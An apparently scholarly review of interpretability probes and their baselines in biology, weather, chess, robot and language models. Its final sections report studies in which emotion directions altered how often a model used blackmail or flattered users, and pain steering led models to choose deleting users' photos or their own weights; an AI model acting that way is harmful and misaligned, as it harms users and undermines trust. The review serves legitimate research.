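An attention weight sets how much one token's vector draws on another's. In a single-cell model the tokens are genes, so some researchers have interpreted these weights as a map of which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov (February 2026) tested that interpretation on scGPT and Geneformer with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, another single-author preprint.

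The attention weights do reflect some biology. In Geneformer's first layer, they are higher for genes whose proteins interact (an AUC of 0.64 against a database of interactions). In layer 15, they match known regulatory pairs with an AUC of 0.75. It is unclear how much of this remains after removing simple expression statistics, because one analysis found that 76% of the regulatory signal disappeared and another found that 97% survived.

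Experiments in which researchers turn down one gene and record which others change provide a stricter reference. Kendiukhov used 280 such experiments on K562, a human leukaemia cell line. Attention in layer 13 predicted the affected genes about as well as correlation between the genes' expression levels did, with AUCs of 0.704 and 0.703 respectively.

Three much simpler statistics did better, each with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.88: a gene's variance, its average expression and the share of cells in which it goes undetected. None of them depends on which gene the researchers turned down, so each gives the same ranking for every experiment. They work because some genes are more likely than others to show a change, whatever its cause.

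Together, the three statistics reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation (0.747 against 0.658), but adding it to the simple statistics raised their score of 0.942 by only 0.0001. Comparing attention only with correlation would have led to a different conclusion for each cell line.

Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known regulatory pairs and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Without the top 50, the AUC was 0.701, not significantly lower than the original 0.704, whereas without 20 random heads it fell to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads do not causally contribute to predicting the effects of perturbations.

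The position of the heads may explain this result. The starting score of 0.704 equals that of attention in layer 13. If the later scores also come from layer 13, switching off heads in the layers after it can't affect them. Attention matches known regulatory pairs best in the late layers, while most random heads lie before layer 13. Switching off all of layer 14 left the score unchanged, as this explanation predicts.

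Switching off the regulatory heads changed Geneformer's own output 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads. The ablation therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't need them.

The comparison with simple statistics doesn't depend on the ablation, and it is the stronger result. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the evaluation lacks a decisive positive control, a case in which the same tests recover known regulation.

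### Contacts between residues in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Residues far apart in the chain can end up next to each other, forming a long-range contact. Researchers can check predicted contacts against atom positions measured by experiments such as X-ray crystallography. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) counted two residues as a long-range contact if they were more than 24 places apart in the chain and their central carbon atoms were less than 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) apart.

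When two residues are in contact, a mutation in one can favour a matching mutation in the other, which leaves a trace in protein sequences. Suppose two touching residues need opposite charges. In half of the related proteins, the first is positive and the second negative, and in the other half the charges are reversed. Neither charge can be predicted on its own, but each determines the other. A protein language model, which learns to fill in hidden residues, can therefore predict better by linking the two positions.

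In 2021, Rao and colleagues and Vig and colleagues showed that attention in protein language models predicts which residues are in contact, even though the models learn only from sequences, according to *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Shared ancestry is a confound, because related proteins inherit many residues together whether or not those residues touch. Models can also learn ancestry, as the title of *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* states.

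Zhang and colleagues tested ESM-2, a protein language model, without fitting a probe. They changed each residue $i$ to each amino acid $a$ and recorded how much the network's score for each amino acid $b$ at every position $j$ changed:

$$J_{iajb} = f_{jb}(x_{i\to a}) - f_{jb}(x), \qquad c_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{iajb}^2} .$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for the sequence $x$. A large $c_{ij}$ means that changing residue $i$ strongly affects the prediction for residue $j$. Before ranking the pairs, Zhang and colleagues centred the changes, made them symmetric and corrected for positions that have high values with every other position. For a protein of $L$ residues, they then counted how many of the top $L/2$ long-range pairs were real contacts.

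| Method | Share of top pairs that are real contacts |
|---|---|
| Linear statistics from related sequences | 0.67 |
| Changes in ESM-2's output | 0.80 |
| Supervised readout of ESM-2's attention | 0.87 |

These are averages over 1,431 proteins. The method in the middle row changes the input, so it gives evidence that a probe can't give. ESM-2's predictions for one residue depend on the identity of the residues it touches, but this dependence doesn't require any layer to compute distances in space.

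### Physics or memorised motifs?

Zhang and colleagues argue against the explanation that ESM-2 has learned how physical forces fold a protein chain. Earlier work had found that the model is more accurate for proteins with many relatives in its training data, and the number of relatives wouldn't matter if the model relied on physics.

They also examined 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded region. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's embeddings, generally gave the remaining part the same shape as in the complete protein, even where this exposed water-repelling patches that the missing part would have covered. Such variants probably don't fold that way, but no experiment has measured their actual shapes. AlphaFold2 works from sets of related sequences, and its predictions had the same apparent error.

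ESM-2 might instead store the pattern of contacts for each whole protein family, or smaller pieces that many families share. To test which, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two segments of 11 residues that the full model predicted to be in contact. They then revealed more residues, either next to the segments or at random. If ESM-2 has to recognise the whole protein, both ways of revealing residues should help about equally.

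Revealing neighbouring residues was 2.5 to 3 times as effective. For segments whose centres were 15 residues apart, revealing about 16 neighbours on each outer side restored half of the predicted contacts, while segments more than 100 residues apart needed about 30. The contacts often returned suddenly. In one starch-binding protein, a contact between two helices was missing with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and completely restored with 14.

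Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 has learned which short sequence patterns, or *motifs*, tend to pair up. A rough calculation supports this. Storing every pairwise relationship for 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion parameters. Storing only about four contacts per residue would take 4 billion, which is close to the 3 billion beyond which larger versions of ESM-2 improve little. Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that ESM-2 recognizes whole proteins, because a continuous stretch of residues may identify a protein better than scattered ones.

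The test proteins also came from large families, each with more than 1,000 related sequences. Good contact scores on them don't show that ESM-2 would find contacts in an unfamiliar family. Removing whole families from the training data would test that, just as holding out clades or branches tests a probe.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Recent studies mostly use sparse autoencoders to look for many properties at once. The 2025 study on structure prediction applied them to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model that ESMFold uses. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that an earlier project, InterPLM, found thousands of features in ESM-2 corresponding to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) studies an 8-million-parameter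 version of ESM-2 and splits each layer's 320 activations into 10,240 features.

ESMFold passes ESM-2's embeddings through a "folding trunk", which keeps a vector for each residue and one for each pair of residues. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to ESM-2's last layer, then added features from the trunk.

| Target | ESM-2 alone (AUC) | With trunk features (AUC) |
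|---|---|---|
| Two residues in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Two strands running in the same or opposite directions | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Residue in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Residue buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk adds a lot of information about relations between residues and almost none about single residues. But the score of 0.636 underestimates the contact information in ESM-2, because the probe used only the two residues' vectors and their element-by-element product. The supervised readout in Zhang and colleagues' study shows that contact information is easier to find in the attention between residues. A baseline with ESM-2's attention weights would therefore measure the trunk's contribution more fairly. Unlike ESM-2, the trunk also learned from known protein structures, so its training labels contained information about contacts.

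### Why contacts transferred better than regulation

The results differ partly because of what the training task rewards. Linking two residues that touch improves the prediction of either one. Knowing that gene A regulates gene B helps much less, because the network can predict a hidden value just from how the two rise and fall together. Their mutual information is the same in both directions, so training on it does little to make the network record which gene controls the other. Kendiukhov suggests training on experiments that turn genes up or down, which would reward learning the direction.

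Blood-cell stages are an intermediate case. Stage affects many genes at once, which makes it useful for a network to track but also lets a weighted sum of raw expression recover much of it. The baseline for protein contacts was more demanding because biologists were already predicting them from related sequences, and ESM-2 beat it without being fitted to any structure. The comparable baseline for scGPT would be the same adaptor fitted to raw expression, but that control is missing.

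## Transfer to models of weather, games and robots

Researchers who probe models of weather, chess and robots almost always have a reference to compare against, such as maps of the whole atmosphere every few hours, chess engines that can rate any position, or clocks. It is often harder to determine whether the network already received the target as part of its input.

Microsoft's Aurora and Google DeepMind's GraphCast are neural networks that forecast the weather. Both take the state of the atmosphere at two times, six hours apart, and predict its state six hours after the second. An encoder turns maps of temperature, wind and other variables into activations for each part of the globe. A series of processor blocks updates these activations, and a decoder turns them back into maps.

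### A reference that is also the training data

The usual reference is ERA5, a *reanalysis* of past weather. In a reanalysis, a physics-based model produces a short forecast, software corrects it towards the measurements from that time, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. The resulting map is complete, but where there were no measurements, its values come mostly from the physics-based model.

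A network trained on ERA5 can therefore learn the assumptions and biases of the weather model behind it, along with the behaviour of the air. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, note that this weather model enforces hydrostatic balance, in which pressure falls with height at the rate set by the weight of the air. Copying a well-tested law does no harm, but ERA5 also has known biases in rainfall, so Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, took rainfall from a dataset that also draws on gauges and satellites.

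GraphCast was trained on ERA5, and Aurora was trained partly on it. A probe with ERA5 labels therefore compares each network with its own training data, and an error that appears in both the network and the data will raise the probe's score.

### Probing Aurora for its own inputs

Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, fitted linear probes to the encoder's output on data from two and a half days in July 2024. One probe distinguished land from sea with 99.89% accuracy. But Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input, along with soil type and surface elevation, according to *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024). The probe therefore only shows that the encoder preserves this map.

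The other two targets are simple functions of the inputs. "Extreme heat" means that the temperature near the ground is above a threshold, and Aurora receives that temperature. Atmospheric instability is the K-index,

$$K = (T_{850}-T_{500}) + D_{850} - (T_{700}-D_{700}),$$

where $T$ is temperature, $D$ is the dew point and the subscripts give the pressure level. The dew point follows from temperature and humidity, which are also inputs.

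For heat above the 99th percentile, the probe was 98.99% accurate but found only 80% of the cases. The reported precision and recall imply that about 3% of the points were extreme, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have been almost 97% accurate.

Richards and Balan report no probe on the raw inputs or on a random network, and they don't describe separate fitting and test data. They also take a 98% correlation between the land–sea probe's score and its probability as a sign that Aurora "heavily relies" on the distinction. But the probe calculates that probability from the score, so the correlation isn't evidence about what Aurora relies on.

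Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, looked for structure in the activations without first choosing a target. They pooled the activations of a small version of Aurora over the United States for each day of 2005, then looked for the directions of greatest variation. The largest component, with 24.1% of the variance, separated winter from summer, while stormy days did not form a cluster. The seasonal pattern is unsurprising because Aurora receives the date as an input. The storm result is also weak, because it rests on 17 stormy and 30 calm days, and pooling over a whole country can dilute a storm that covers a small part of it.

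Kasteleyn and Lucic then traced the activations for Europe during the Great Storm of 1987 back to the inputs. They masked the 1% of points around the North Atlantic that had contributed most, which changed the pressure forecast for Europe 3.31 times as much as masking random points did. But Europe covers only about 38% of the region they drew points from. If mainly European points affect a European forecast, masking random points within Europe would already give a ratio of about 2.6.

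### Variables that Aurora never received

Lehmann and colleagues chose harder targets. They froze Aurora and trained a small network of about 300,000 weights to predict each new variable from the processor's output. They trained these networks on data from 2002 to 2014 and tested them on data from 2020.

| Target | Result | Relation to Aurora's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Land or sea | 99.9% accuracy | Identical to an input |
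| Heat above the 99th percentile | 80% of cases found | An input compared with a threshold |
| K-index above 35 | 92% of cases found | A formula of temperature and humidity |
| Season | Largest component | Follows from the date |
| Potential evaporation | Correlation 0.958 | Not an input |
| Soil moisture | Correlation 0.969 | Not an input, but soil type and location are |
| Runoff | Correlation 0.420 | Not an input |

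Lehmann and colleagues found that the readouts worked better for variables more closely related to those Aurora was trained on, and concluded that its activations capture physical relationships. But the same pattern would appear if Aurora merely preserved its inputs and the readouts, which are small networks, learned the relationships themselves. Training the same readouts on the raw inputs would distinguish between these explanations.

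The soil moisture score also needs another baseline. Soil moisture differs far more between a desert and a rainforest than between one week and the next, so a fixed map of long-term averages might also correlate highly with the true values. Subtracting each place's average before computing the correlation would remove this advantage, as subtracting country means did for latitude.

### Decoding an unfinished forecast

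Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, used the network's own decoder as the readout. The decoder expects activations from the last processor block, and earlier blocks arrange information differently. For each block $i$, they therefore fitted a linear map, called a *translator*, from its activations $X_i$ to the final ones:

$$X_{\text{final}} \approx W_i X_i + b_i .$$

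The decoder then turns the translated activations into weather maps. A translator is the same at every location, so it can't move information from one place to another.

They applied the method to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a lower-resolution model that forecasts 24 hours ahead. Their baseline was persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. The table gives the results of skipping the processor completely and decoding the encoder's output.

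| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks skipped | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Squared error as a share of persistence, most variables | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with the full model's predicted change, mid-level pressure pattern | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Same, temperature near the ground | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

GraphCast probably does so well on temperature because it also receives the incoming sunlight as an input.

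Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output is already a first forecast, but the translator may have produced part of that forecast. They trained the translator to match the final activations, which contain the forecast. The encoder's output contains two successive states of the atmosphere, and a linear map can extrapolate from them, for example by continuing part of a recent rise in temperature. Without translators, the early activations decoded into maps with artefacts and impossible values. Fitting translators to an encoder with random weights would show how much the trained encoder contributes. A linear forecast from the two input states would be a stricter baseline than persistence.

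The comparison between blocks is more informative, because every block before the last gets the same kind of translator. In all three models, early blocks mostly changed large weather patterns and later ones added detail. In GraphCast, the average wavenumber (roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe) of the changes to the pressure pattern rose from 13 to 71. The models' predictions of pressure also became accurate in earlier blocks than their predictions of humidity.

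At large scales, the decoded winds were close to geostrophic balance from the start of processing, meaning that the force from pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancelled out. The fitting method weakens this as evidence of learned physics. A map fitted by least squares tends towards averages of many states, and because the balance is a linear relation, an average of balanced states is also balanced. Averaging does not as easily explain the change at small scales, where the imbalance gradually fell by about 30% during processing.

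### Editing a hurricane in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processor layers to turn the 512 activations at each location into 4,096 features. They then tested each feature against tropical cyclones that people had marked on weather maps. These labels are more independent of the network than ERA5's own variables, although the maps still came from weather data.

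The feature that best matched cyclones, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, which is good for a single feature when locations without a cyclone outnumber those with one by about 10,000 to 1. The best single activation scored 0.01, but this is an easy baseline to beat. A linear probe on all 512 activations, or a simple rule based on wind and pressure, would be a fairer comparison. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pattern holds up the usual movement of weather. The best F1 score for blocking was 0.1.

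Other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast does not receive as input. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice extent, though they stress that they show only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, and GraphCast receives the time of year, so a feature could follow the ice by tracking the time of year alone. A better test would be whether the feature is weaker in years with unusually little ice. An autoencoder trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had features with daily and yearly rhythms, so a rhythm alone doesn't show that the network learned anything in training.

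For the cyclone feature, they went further and edited it. If $v$ is the activation vector at a location, $\alpha$ the strength of the feature there and $w$ its direction, the edit is

$$v' = v + \gamma\,\alpha\, w .$$

A positive $\gamma$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. They started a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify, and repeated the edit at each of the 40 steps. As $\gamma$ increased from −0.5 to 0.5, winds became steadily stronger and central pressure lower. The storm grew unrealistically at the largest value, but at the others it kept roughly its usual path and weakened over land.

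The F1 score could not rule out that feature 3243 only labels storms, with no effect on the forecast. The edit does rule this out. It also shows that the later layers turn one change into several that fit together. Around a hurricane, the pressure gradient should match the wind speed $u$ at distance $r$ from the eye:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{u^2}{r} + f u ,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure and $f$ reflects the Earth's rotation. For moderate edits, the forecast winds still matched those calculated from the forecast pressure.

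MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the network may have restored this balance after the edit, since it had many layers and steps to do so. They also report no comparison with equally large edits to other features that are active in the storm. Editing a feature for strong wind in general might have produced the same result. Because the edit multiplies existing activity, it can't show whether the feature could create a cyclone in calm air.

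### Chess concepts during AlphaZero's training

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed it for concepts that programmers had written into conventional chess engines, such as mobility and king safety. An engine can compute an exact value for each of its concepts in any position, but that value depends on the engine's own definition. If a probe for king safety scores poorly, AlphaZero may represent king safety differently from the engine, or not at all.

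"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" uses sparse linear probes at every block of the network and at many points during training. Its "what-when-where plots" show how well a probe can predict each concept at each block and point in training. Probes of the same kind on the network's input served as a baseline, and many concepts were easier to predict from the internal activations.

Probing a network at different points in training adds a control, because the architecture and test positions stay the same while the training changes. Three made-up concepts illustrate what this method can distinguish.

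| Concept | R² from the input | R² from the untrained network | R² from the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The trained scores for B and C are almost equal, but training made only B much easier to read. The architecture alone accounts for most of C's score. Concept A could be a material count, which assigns fixed points to each piece and so is already a weighted sum of an input that records the piece on each square.

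Probes began to detect many concepts in AlphaZero at about the same point early in training, when its choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way, so the order probably wasn't due to the particular starting weights. The timing suggests that the concepts matter for play, but it can't show which of them changed the moves because many appeared together.

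McGrath and colleagues also used regression to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from the engine's concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. Regression weights are hard to interpret when concepts are correlated. For example, the side with more pieces usually has more moves available, so the weight on material may partly reflect the effect of mobility, or the reverse.

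McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. As in the edits to Othello-GPT's board, researchers could shift the activations along a probe's direction to remove a knight. They could then compare the network's new evaluation with its evaluation of the real position without the knight.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that no chess engine defines. The researchers had no outside value to compare these concepts with, so they checked that they could teach each one to another AI agent, and asked four leading grandmasters to learn them from example positions.

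### Task progress in a robot's control model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and produces movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, whose shuffled-label test came up earlier, probed one such model, π0.5, for how much of a task remained. They used 5,000 successful demonstrations of ten tasks in a simulator, such as putting a fruit on a plate. At step $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ steps, the target is

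$$\tau = 1-\frac{t}{T} .$$

This reference takes no effort to obtain and has no measurement error, but it measures elapsed time rather than achievement, so a robot that hesitates for ten seconds still counts as making progress throughout.

A linear probe reached an R² of 0.95, and a simple calculation shows how much of that a stopwatch could achieve. Suppose it knows only the average length $\bar T$ and predicts $1-t/\bar T$. Its error is $\frac{t}{T}\left(1-\frac{T}{\bar T}\right)$. The fraction $t/T$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3 and its variance is 1/12. If the standard deviation of the lengths is a share $c$ of their average, and each demonstration counts equally,

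$$R^2 = 1-\frac{c^2/3}{1/12} = 1-4c^2 .$$

The stopwatch scores 0.96 when lengths vary by 10% and 0.84 when they vary by 20%. π0.5 does not receive the time, so the probe must infer it from the robot's sensor readings. But the arm's position may be enough, since successful demonstrations of one task tend to follow similar paths. Demonstrations with pauses, or at different speeds, would help separate progress from time.

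Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the probe's reading depends on the instruction. They changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" without changing the images, and the reading hardly changed. They then trained a new probe at a deeper layer, labeling every swapped instruction "no progress". This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary instructions was only 0.33.

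In all ten trials with a changed instruction, the robot still reached for the original object. The first probe's reading didn't change either, so it matched what the robot was doing, although the paper interprets this as a failure. The second probe learned to report the object named in the instruction.

The baseline on raw observations is too weak to be useful. On one task, a probe on π0.5's activations had an R² of 0.807 in new conditions, compared with −2,628 for a probe on the raw observations. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress can't be read linearly from the observations. But the observation probe's estimates of progress, which ranges from 0 to 1, were off by 12 on average, which suggests that the fit itself failed. A penalised probe on the joint positions would be a stronger baseline.

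Steering also failed. Adding 0.2 to the decoded progress at the first layer did not change the progress decoded at later layers or move the robot's actions towards those from later in the demonstration. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that they tried only one direction, layer and size of edit. Even a robot that used progress might have failed this test, because the cameras still showed the arm in its earlier position.

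The probe may still be useful as an alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues disturbed the camera images partway through a task and raised an alarm when

$$V = \hat\tau - \left(1-\frac{t}{\bar T}\right)$$

exceeded a threshold, where $\hat\tau$ is the probe's reading. On kinds of disturbance that the rival detectors had not trained on, this separated disturbed from normal episodes with an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.894 for the best rival.

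Episode length could also explain some of this result. If $\hat\tau$ were a constant, $V$ would still rise with every step, so the alarm would flag the longest episodes. Disturbed robots that fail may keep going until a time limit. Comparing the probe's alarm with one based only on episode length would show how much the probe adds.

### How the three fields compare

| | Weather | Chess | Robots |
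|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Complete maps, but partly a model's output and often the training data | Exact under the engine's definition | Exact for time, indirect for progress |
| Natural baseline | Raw inputs, persistence, long-term averages | The board position | A stopwatch, joint positions |
| Checking an edit | Physical laws and the behaviour of real storms | Evaluations of real positions | Often unclear what the robot should do |

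Chess has the clearest reference, but among these studies the hurricane edit gives the best evidence that a model uses what a probe finds, because physics predicts how wind and pressure should change together. For a robot, researchers would need an edit with an equally clear prediction. For example, they could change the decoded position of the target object and check whether the arm reaches for the new position.

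## Transfer to language models: truth, emotion and other inner states

Researchers can look up where Oslo is, but they have no external measure of whether a language model takes a statement to be true or is in a state that resembles fear. They therefore use one of three substitutes: labels on the text the model reads, the model's behaviour, or a known state deliberately induced in the model.

A label used as a substitute for an inner state can differ from that state. Suppose a model has correct beliefs about 80 of 100 statements and mistaken beliefs about the other 20. A probe that read those beliefs perfectly would agree with the true answers only 80% of the time, so a probe that agreed 90% of the time would have to misread the model's beliefs about at least ten statements.

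### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without truth labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. All the first texts end in "Yes" and all the second in "No", so the researchers subtract each group's average to stop the probe from just reading the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Fitting minimises the average over all questions of

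$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. With $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25.

Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method finds two groups of answers without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Their evaluation therefore used the true labels, but only to make one binary choice per test set.

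Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a logistic regression fitted to the true labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it was not simply reading the answer that the model was about to give.

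### Other features satisfy the same rule

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that probes for properties other than truth can also minimize this loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has zero loss, because its two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero.

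The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that fitting will find them. A feature that affects both texts in the same way gives $p^+=p^-$, which the loss penalises. To read the animal property, a linear probe needs a direction along which mentioning an animal moves the "Yes" and "No" texts opposite ways. Whether a network contains such directions has to be tested by experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent probes can detect a feature unrelated to the intended one. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance (50%). Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly.

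In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that the first principal component of the differences between paired activations gives predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search. The consistency rule therefore seems to contribute little, and the method mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, but the next most prominent one need not reflect knowledge.

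Barenholtz cites another critique, Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), for the finding that truth probes fail to generalise in basic ways. The proof about the loss applies to any model, but the experiments with Chinchilla can't show how well truth probes work on current models. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector needs more than a truth probe. It would have to identify what the model believes, including its mistaken beliefs.

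### Directions for emotion and pain

Studies of emotion have relied on labelled text. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study in which Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The resulting directions predicted what a character was feeling and also affected how often the model used blackmail or flattered the user. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", a term that does not imply subjective experience. The labels describe the characters' emotions, so decoding them doesn't show that the model itself is in those states.

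In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in the activations of 25 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. Every sentence ended with "I feel:". They computed the pain direction as the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after removing the directions in which the controls varied most. On held-out sentences, this direction separated pain sentences from controls with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00.

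Subtracting the controls makes the pain direction look specific to pain almost automatically. Its cosine similarity was only 0.12 with a direction for fear and 0.21 with one for negative emotion, but these values rose to 0.58 and 0.77 when Tagliabue and colleagues measured all the directions from neutral text. For example, suppose neutral text sits at $(0,0)$, fear at $(1,0)$ and pain at $(1,1)$, where the first coordinate is unpleasantness. Measured from neutral text, pain and fear have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If we instead define the pain direction as pain minus fear, it becomes $(0,1)$, and its similarity with the fear direction is zero.

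### What the words alone reveal

Barenholtz repeated both analyses with averaged word vectors, the baseline that recovered a rough map of the world. He used the original sentences for pain. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their emotion stories, so he used 709 other stories about 12 emotions. Another researcher had generated these by giving the same instructions to a smaller model.

| Test | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
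|---|---|---|
| Pain and matched controls (AUC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain and intense positive experiences (AUC) | 0.66–0.71 | Separate in all 25 models, no values given |
| Similarity of the pain and sadness directions (cosine) | 0.10–0.19 | 0.38 |
| One emotion and the other eleven (AUC) | 0.84–0.88 | No score on the same stories |

The word vectors gave the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. The vector for the emotion's name, with no direction fitted to any stories, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Banning the name of an emotion doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. A story about desperation may still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left.

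Word vectors also reproduced how pain's similarity to fear depends on the choice of baseline. A high AUC on these sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything about pain or emotion beyond the meanings of individual words. But the language models distinguish pain from excitement better than word averages, which largely confuse the two.

This baseline can't account for some of the evidence. An average of word vectors ignores word order, and it barely changes when a story says that a hiker has been missing for fifty hours instead of one. Sofroniew and colleagues used scenarios like this, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. Researchers also can't use word vectors to test the effects of altering a model's activations.

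### Whose pain?

Tagliabue and colleagues found one result that word averages do not reproduce. They ran 420 short conversations through the models and measured the activations just before each model's reply. The readings below are in standard deviations from the average conversation.

| Conversation | Reading on the pain direction |
|---|---|
| The user insults, rejects or otherwise mistreats the model | +0.43 |
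| The user is kind to the model | −0.03 |
| Neutral conversation | −0.35 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 |

Readings were 1.03 higher for mistreatment of the model than for descriptions of the user's own suffering. With four sets of word vectors, this gap ranged from −0.44 to +0.30. Directions for fear and negative emotion instead gave higher readings for the user's suffering.

However, the kind messages also raise the reading, from −0.35 to −0.03, which is about two-fifths of the rise that mistreatment produces. Some of the rise under mistreatment may therefore come simply from talking *to* the model about itself. When the researchers rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot"), the rise above neutral fell by about half.

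The lowest reading, −1.43, came from users in physical pain, such as someone with a broken arm. This is strange because the researchers built the pain direction partly from sentences about physical injury. One possible explanation is that the direction tracks the pain of whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't distinguish this from tracking the model's own pain.

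### Steering towards pain

Adding the pain direction to a model's activations should have pain-like effects if the direction represents a pain-like state. Tagliabue and colleagues first tried this with neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As they increased the strength, the outputs of all 25 models moved from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and most models eventually produced repetition or nonsense. This is weak evidence of a pain-like state, because adding any direction makes the words associated with it more likely, and the words associated with this one include "worthless" and "shame".

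The behavioural tests are more informative. In these tests, Qwen 2.5 models chose between two buttons after being fine-tuned not to automatically deny having feelings. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model picked the first option.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
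| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

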